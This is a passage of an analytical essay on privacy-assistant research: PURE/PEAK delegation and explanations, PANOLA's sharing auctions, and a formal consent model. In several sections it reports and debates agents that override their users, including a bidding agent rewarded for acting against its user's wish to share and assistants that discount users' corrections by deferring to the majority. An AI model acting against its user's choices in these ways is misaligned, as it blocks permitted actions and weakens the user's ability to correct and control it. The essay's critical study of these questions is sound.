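| Opposing, private | 56% | 55% | No |
| Opposing, public | 90% | 85% | No |
| Collaborative, private | 93% | 91% | Yes |
| Collaborative, public | 98% | 91% | No |
| Weak, private | 72% | 73% | No |
| Weak, public | 80% | 70% | No |

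The five-point rule is strange. PEAK is equally accurate on uncertain Collaborative photos whether the label is private or public, but PURE rejects the public ones because PEAK does even better on easy photos. The rule does have a fortunate result. PURE accepts only "private" from PEAK, so PEAK can't expose a photo that PURE would have referred to its user. (This assumes that the table refers to PEAK's own labels, as it must if the rule is to work for new photos, whose correct labels nobody knows.)

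On the test photos, PEAK makes 542 decisions that PURE would have left to the user, and gets 93% to 94% of them right. The share of decisions that goes to the user falls from 34% to 23%, while accuracy on the decisions the system keeps barely changes, from 0.963 to 0.959. The number of mistakes the user never sees rises from about 122 with PURE alone to about 158 with the combined system. The additional mistakes all hide photos that could have been public, which most users would probably forgive.

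A user could also get fewer questions by raising PURE's threshold, but the study does not compare PEAK with this simpler option. PURE's earlier results allow a rough comparison. When it handed back 25% of the photos, its accuracy on the rest was 0.95. The combined system asks slightly less often and is about one percentage point more accurate, so PEAK adds a small improvement. Both assistants also had an easier test than the training data would suggest. Aycı notes that viewers agreed about all the private photos in the test set, so the results are little guide to how either assistant handles disputed photos.

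The authors want to reduce delegation to spare users effort. People have limited attention and may decide more carefully when they have fewer photos to consider. This is plausible, but the study counts photos and does not measure effort or the quality of people's decisions. Explanations are supposed to help people judge what an assistant does, but here they reduce the number of decisions people make. PURE could partly offset this by listing the photos that PEAK decided on, with the explanations, for the user to review when she has time.

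### Which model the explanation describes

An explanation is faithful if it describes the process that produced the decision. PEAK's explanations describe its random forest, which uses tags and topics, whereas PURE's neural network uses the image itself and has no topics. For the 542 photos that PEAK takes over, the forest chose the label, so the explanation at least concerns the right model, but it can't show why PURE was uncertain.

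The larger problem is with the 66% of photos that PURE decides itself. If the combined assistant showed PEAK's explanations for these, it would give one model's reasons for another model's decisions. The two models have error rates of about 11% and 12%, so they could disagree on as many as 23% of the photos. Even when they agree, PURE may have relied on a visual detail that none of the 20 topics captures. Aycı and colleagues say PEAK can be applied to any machine-learning model, but they calculate contributions only for their own forest.

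A designer could avoid the mismatch by letting PEAK label every photo, since it is almost as accurate as PURE. But PEAK has no uncertainty score, and its categories are a crude substitute for one. The designer could instead explain PURE's network directly, but would again face the difficulty of turning visual features into reasons that ordinary users can follow.

Users also have no way to correct an explanation. The authors leave collecting feedback and using it to update the explanations to future work. Aycı gives the example of a person who finds the first topic useful but not the second. For now, a user who thinks that Room is irrelevant to her privacy can only overrule the label, and PEAK may give her the same reason for the next photo.

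## Who decides when user and agent disagree

PURE gives its user more control than PEAK does. Besides the delegation threshold, she can adjust how heavily PURE penalizes exposing a private photo, and she can add her own labels. These controls leave her in charge, but in other work Yolum describes agents that act against their user's choice.

### Two ways to steer PURE

Aycı and colleagues compared a user who considers exposing a private photo as bad as hiding a public one with a user who considers it ten times as bad. With the second setting, PURE would expose 9% of private photos instead of 14%, and hide 11% of public ones instead of 8%. Most people would probably accept that trade-off, and overall accuracy rose slightly, from 0.89 to 0.90, so the cautious setting looks like a sensible default.

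A setting of ten makes PURE multiply misleading evidence by ten before it calculates the training penalty, but the penalty does not rise in proportion. If a private photo has 20 units of evidence for "public", the penalty only about doubles, from 2.09 to 4.31. With 0.2 units, it rises from 0.02 to 0.43. The setting therefore mostly discourages weak evidence that a private photo is public. PURE still picks the likelier label for a new photo, whereas a user who thought exposure was ten times as bad as needlessly hiding a photo would want it to hide any photo with more than a one-in-eleven chance of being private.

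To test personal labels, the researchers took the three people who had labelled the most photos in PicAlert. They tuned PURE on each person's labels and, for comparison, on labels from others. The table gives the share of photos that PURE delegated at a threshold of 0.7:

| | Before tuning | Tuned on the person's own labels | Tuned on other people's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 32% | 21% | 37% |
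| User 2 | 34% | 24% | 30% |
| User 3 | 38% | 24% | 31% |

Extra training can make a network more confident regardless of who supplied the labels, which is why the comparison matters. For User 3, half of the 14-point drop also appeared with other people's labels. On average, though, delegation fell from 35% to 23% with personal labels and only to 33% with other people's, so the personal labels seem to account for most of the average drop.

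Three people are too few to show how large the effect usually is. Even if tuning were as likely to raise delegation as to lower it, all three figures would fall by chance one time in eight. These three people were also unusually diligent, and they had labelled strangers' photos. More importantly, the comparison measures how often PURE delegated decisions to the user, not how often it was right. If tuning had made PURE more confident but no more accurate, the table could look the same and the users would be worse off.

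### When the agent goes its own way

Yolum's lecture describes an assistant that can say "I got this" as one that puts the norms of a situation above its user's instructions. TURP, an assistant by Kökciyan and Yolum for connected devices, gathers information that may point to several contexts, chooses one and follows that context's norms. Aycı and colleagues write that TURP initially trusts every device equally and adjusts its trust after feedback.

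Some departures from an instruction are easy to defend. A user who told her assistant never to reveal health information was probably not thinking of her own doctor, so answering the doctor's question would break the letter of her instruction but arguably serve its purpose. The assistant could also ask her first, which would take a few seconds.

"With all due respect" goes further, because the assistant may override a user even when her choice is clear. Yolum bases the idea on two lines of work. With Can Kurtan, she built assistants that imitate a user's friends and share only content similar to what the friends share. These assistants keep one table of tags from the user's own pictures and another from pictures friends have shared with her. With Onuralp Ulusoy, she built assistants that learn from other assistants. Yolum says that before such an assistant overrides its user, it can check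 whether her choices are the best and whether other users act similarly.

### What PANOLA does

Ulusoy and Yolum (2022) designed the assistant PANOLA for content that belongs to several people, such as a group picture. The people in the picture may disagree about sharing it, so their assistants hold an auction. Utrecht University's *Going once, going twice… shared!* gives the example of four colleagues choosing between two similar pictures. One colleague's eyes are closed in one picture, so they prefer the other.

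Each assistant bids for or against sharing, and the side with the higher total wins. Winners pay their bids from a limited budget. An assistant whose bid changed the result pays an extra tax, which discourages exaggerated bids. Aydın, Demir and Yolum (2026), in *Privacy for Everyone*, describe three people photographed on a beach at night. One is happy to share such pictures, one strongly objects, and one likes beach pictures but avoids night ones. Under the simple bidding rule in their experiments, the person in favour would bid between 10 and 15 and the objector between 15 and 20. The third is almost indifferent and would bid between 1 and 5 for a randomly chosen side. The picture will probably stay private, although only one person firmly objects.

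PANOLA learns how much to bid, starting from its user's stated policy or earlier decisions. It then uses reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of bids that led to good outcomes for the user. It also considers how much she values the content and how willing she is to go along with the group.

In his doctoral thesis, *Privacy in Collaborative Systems*, which includes this work, Ulusoy (2022) used simulations and case studies to evaluate how well the approach preserves privacy, equity and usability. He concludes that it takes each user's concerns into account, whatever their knowledge or motivation. The clearest results are for the auction without the learning assistant. In simulated networks of 1,000 users, it gave about 95% of people the access that the co-owners' policies called for. The figure for a standard auction was about 88% when some agents could outbid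 the rest, and 76% when those agents had unlimited budgets. This is good evidence that the budget rules prevent abuse. It is little evidence about overrides, because a result counted as a success when it matched the users' own policies, so an agent that was right to depart from them would have scored lower.

PANOLA does more than advise, because it bids without asking its user about every picture. But in the article's abstract, PANOLA learns its user's preferences and bids accordingly, which bears little resemblance to the assistant in the lecture. If the user loses the auction, the group has overruled her, even though her own assistant bid according to her preferences. The assistant in the lecture has more power, because it can itself reject her choice when other people choose differently.

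### An agent rewarded for disobeying

*Privacy for Everyone* contains a clearer case of an agent that goes against its user. Aydın and colleagues trained two kinds of bidding agent. A self-oriented agent observes only its own user's preferences and earns rewards for satisfying them. A privacy-aware agent also observes how the others chose in the previous auction and their average satisfaction.

The privacy-aware agent can earn a higher reward by disobeying its user than by obeying. Suppose its user wants to share a picture and someone else in it does not. The agent scores −0.5 if it bids for sharing and the picture is shared, but 0.75 if it bids against sharing and the picture stays private. It never gains by working against a user who wants privacy, so it learns to override its user only to keep things private. This asymmetry is sensible because the user can still share a private picture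 later but may never be able to take back one that others have copied.

The researchers tested each agent against three others with different preferences, on pictures it had not seen in training. One set of invented pictures had up to five features each, such as "beach" or "night", and the other had up to 15. These are the average results per 1,000 auctions:

| Pictures | Agent | Outcomes the user wanted | Shared although the user objected | Shared although someone else objected |
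|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 features | Self-oriented | 524 | 156 | 62 |
| Up to 5 features | Privacy-aware | 396 | 157 | 59 |
| Up to 15 features | Self-oriented | 733 | 130 | 113 |
| Up to 15 features | Privacy-aware | 555 | 80 | 67 |

With the simpler pictures, the user of the privacy-aware agent lost 128 favourable outcomes, and almost nobody gained. Others suffered three fewer violations, which is well within the variation between runs. With the more complex pictures, she lost 177 favourable outcomes, but others suffered 46 fewer violations and she suffered 50 fewer. By subtraction, she could not share about 365 pictures that she wanted to share, up from about 137.

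Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse a violation is than a missed post. Aydın and colleagues count a violation as three times as bad in their formula for user satisfaction. By that standard, the 50 violations she avoided make up for about 150 of the 228 extra blocked pictures, so she ends up somewhat worse off. If the 46 violations that others avoided count equally, the group is better off overall, at least before counting any of the others' pictures that were blocked. But the researchers generated all the preferences at random, and real friends probably agree more often. Aydın and colleagues leave evaluation with human participants to future research.

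This kind of override also has a different justification from the one in the lecture. The agent disobeys its user for the sake of other people in the picture, who never agreed to appear online. This reason is closer to "Fair enough", and much easier to defend than overriding a user for her own good.

### Should an assistant know better than its user?

Yolum defends overriding by asking whether an assistant should know little about privacy and not care to learn, just because the user it represents is like that. Put this way, it seems obvious that it shouldn't. People hire lawyers and accountants for expertise they don't have themselves, and an assistant that repeated its user's mistakes would be of little use.

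The argument is stronger if an uninformed choice carries less authority. Yolum's doctoral supervisor Munindar Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, lists conditions for valid consent, including that the person pays attention, has true and complete beliefs about what she is agreeing to, and is not coerced. Singh points out that users cannot easily work out how companies will combine and analyse their information, and cannot negotiate the terms. If someone taps "share" without knowing who will see the picture, an assistant that stops her is hardly overriding a considered decision.

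Even when a user's privacy choice is unusual, the assistant should not necessarily replace it with other people's. Someone who posts photos of her surgical scars to encourage other patients may be the only one among her friends to do so. An assistant that compares her with them would classify her as an outlier and hide the photos, although she has thought about it more carefully than any of them. The assistant cannot tell from an unusual choice alone whether it comes from ignorance or from unusual circumstances.

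It is also odd for Yolum to appeal to the majority, since her case for privacy assistants starts from how badly people manage their privacy. If she is right, an assistant that learns from the majority may learn its carelessness. The problem could get worse as assistants spread, because once most of them copy one another, their agreement is no longer evidence that many people have judged the matter for themselves.

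The most serious objection to letting an agent override its user is that the agent becomes harder to correct. When PURE mislabels a photo, the user can overrule it, and her correction can become training data. An agent that treats her disagreement as a sign of ignorance may discount the correction it needs. If it wrongly keeps a photo private, she may not even notice the mistake, because friends who never saw the photo won't complain.

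The override in Yolum's lecture is meant to protect the user's privacy, so it should not publish what the user wants to hide. The rewards in *Privacy for Everyone* follow the same principle. Yolum does not say how an assistant should distinguish an uninformed user from an unusual one, whose behaviour it should compare the user's with, or whether the user would learn of an override and be able to reverse it.

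Yolum also doesn't separate refusing a request from overriding the user. In one passage of the lecture, an assistant that disagrees does not take the requested action, and in another it overrides the user. If an assistant refuses to post a picture and explains why, the user can still post it herself, whereas an assistant that prevents her from posting takes the decision away from her. Yolum's argument about the ignorant user supports refusal well, because refusing and explaining give the user the knowledge she lacked. It supports prevention much less, at least when the picture concerns nobody else.

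### Consent as a formal rule

*Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy* (Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2025), which Yolum co-wrote, addresses what an agent needs permission for. It starts from the concept of sovereignty, which a person has over the things that legal or moral rights reserve to her, such as her body, her goods and what she knows. Social norms forbid others to interfere with these. Consent is her act of lifting the consequences of breaking such a norm, for a particular purpose and under particular conditions.

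In the model, each instance of consent has five parts: the giver, the receiver, a set of agreed norms, the receiver's stated goal, and the action that needs consent. The norms usually include an authorisation, which specifies when the receiver may act and when the permission expires, and a commitment by the receiver to achieve the stated goal. If any of the five parts changes, the old consent no longer applies. Apeiron and colleagues give the example of a shopping site that infers from a customer's browsing that she is pregnant and starts recommending baby products, which her earlier consent did not cover.

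Before acting, an agent checks who owns the thing it would use or affect. It may go ahead if it is the owner or already has authorisation. Otherwise it has to ask the owner for consent, state its goal and negotiate. An owner can also give consent without being asked, for instance by telling Facebook that it may delete her hacked account.

Giving or withdrawing consent requires an outward act. A private change of mind has no effect, and neither does the passage of time alone. If a parent lets a child take the car and then goes to sleep, the permission still holds. Either side can withdraw by telling the other, which ends the agreement and allows a new negotiation.

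The paper's main example is a real dispute over Facebook's Tag Suggestions, which identified faces in photos. Facebook allegedly stored biometric data without consent, which an Illinois law prohibits. Suppose that a user lets Facebook scan a photo to suggest a tag, but not collect biometric data. The permission starts when she uploads the photo and expires if she deletes her account, and Facebook commits to suggesting a tag after the scan. The model then sorts what may happen as follows:

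| Event | State of the consent |
|---|---|
| Facebook rejects the ban on collecting biometric data | Deferred: there is no agreement, and Facebook may not scan |
| Facebook scans the photo, suggests a tag and stores no biometric data | Honoured |
| Facebook scans the photo but suggests no tag | Violated |
| The user deletes her account before the scan | Unrealised |
| The user changes her settings before the scan | Renegotiate: the permission has ended |

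If Facebook stores biometric data, it breaks a prohibition that the user's consent did not lift. A record showing only that she clicked "agree" would not show this, because it would not link her permission to a purpose.

The commitment needs a deadline, because without one a check made between the scan and the suggestion would record a violation. Someone who consents to the posting of a picture may also be unable to withdraw that consent once the agent posts it, because "honoured" is a final state and the agreement can end there. To have the picture taken down later, she would need to have negotiated removal as an extra norm.

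The consent model has barely been tested. *Operationalizing Consent as an Abstraction for Responsible Autonomy in Sociotechnical Systems*, a master's thesis at Utrecht, simulated agents that use the model while sharing resources. It used three agent personas and varied the agents' sensitivity to consent to study the effects on each persona and on the whole system. It also includes a feasibility test of whether large language models can reason with the consent model. Such simulations can show what happens when agents follow the rules, but not whether the rules match what people mean by consent. Apeiron (2025), in *Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence*, plans a user study to compare the model's outcomes with people's expectations.

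### What the consent model implies for overrides

Apeiron and colleagues do not discuss the overrides in Yolum's lecture, but their rules apply to them fairly directly. A user's photo belongs to her, so her assistant needs her authorisation to delete it or change who can see it. Permission to label her photos would not cover hiding them, which is a different action.

A user could give that authorisation in advance. Someone who knows that she posts rashly after parties might let her assistant hold back any picture taken after midnight until noon the next day. This would be a reasonable override, and it answers the worry about the majority's habits because she chooses the rule herself. But she could also cancel the rule at one in the morning by telling the assistant. An override based on this kind of consent lasts only as long as she accepts it, unless she has agreed to make cancelling harder,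 which seems right for most purposes.

An assistant that refuses to post a picture does nothing to the picture, so it needs no consent, although it may break a commitment if it had promised to post. The model supports the distinction between refusing to help and preventing the user from acting.

The model does not address the best argument for overriding the user, which is that she does not understand what she is choosing. It records what she agreed to, but not what she knew or whether she was paying attention, the conditions on Singh's list. Apeiron and colleagues allow the negotiation to be an ordinary consent request on a website, so a hurried click on "accept all" could count as consent, which is the practice Yolum criticises.

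The model also assumes that every resource has a single owner. Several people have a claim to a group picture, and one person's objection may be a good reason for another's assistant to disobey its user. Apeiron leaves this case to future research, along with the question of how far consent extends when one agent passes it on to another. The model therefore does not yet cover shared photos, where the case for overriding a user is strongest. It gives a fairly clear answer about a user's own photos, where overriding is hardest to justify.
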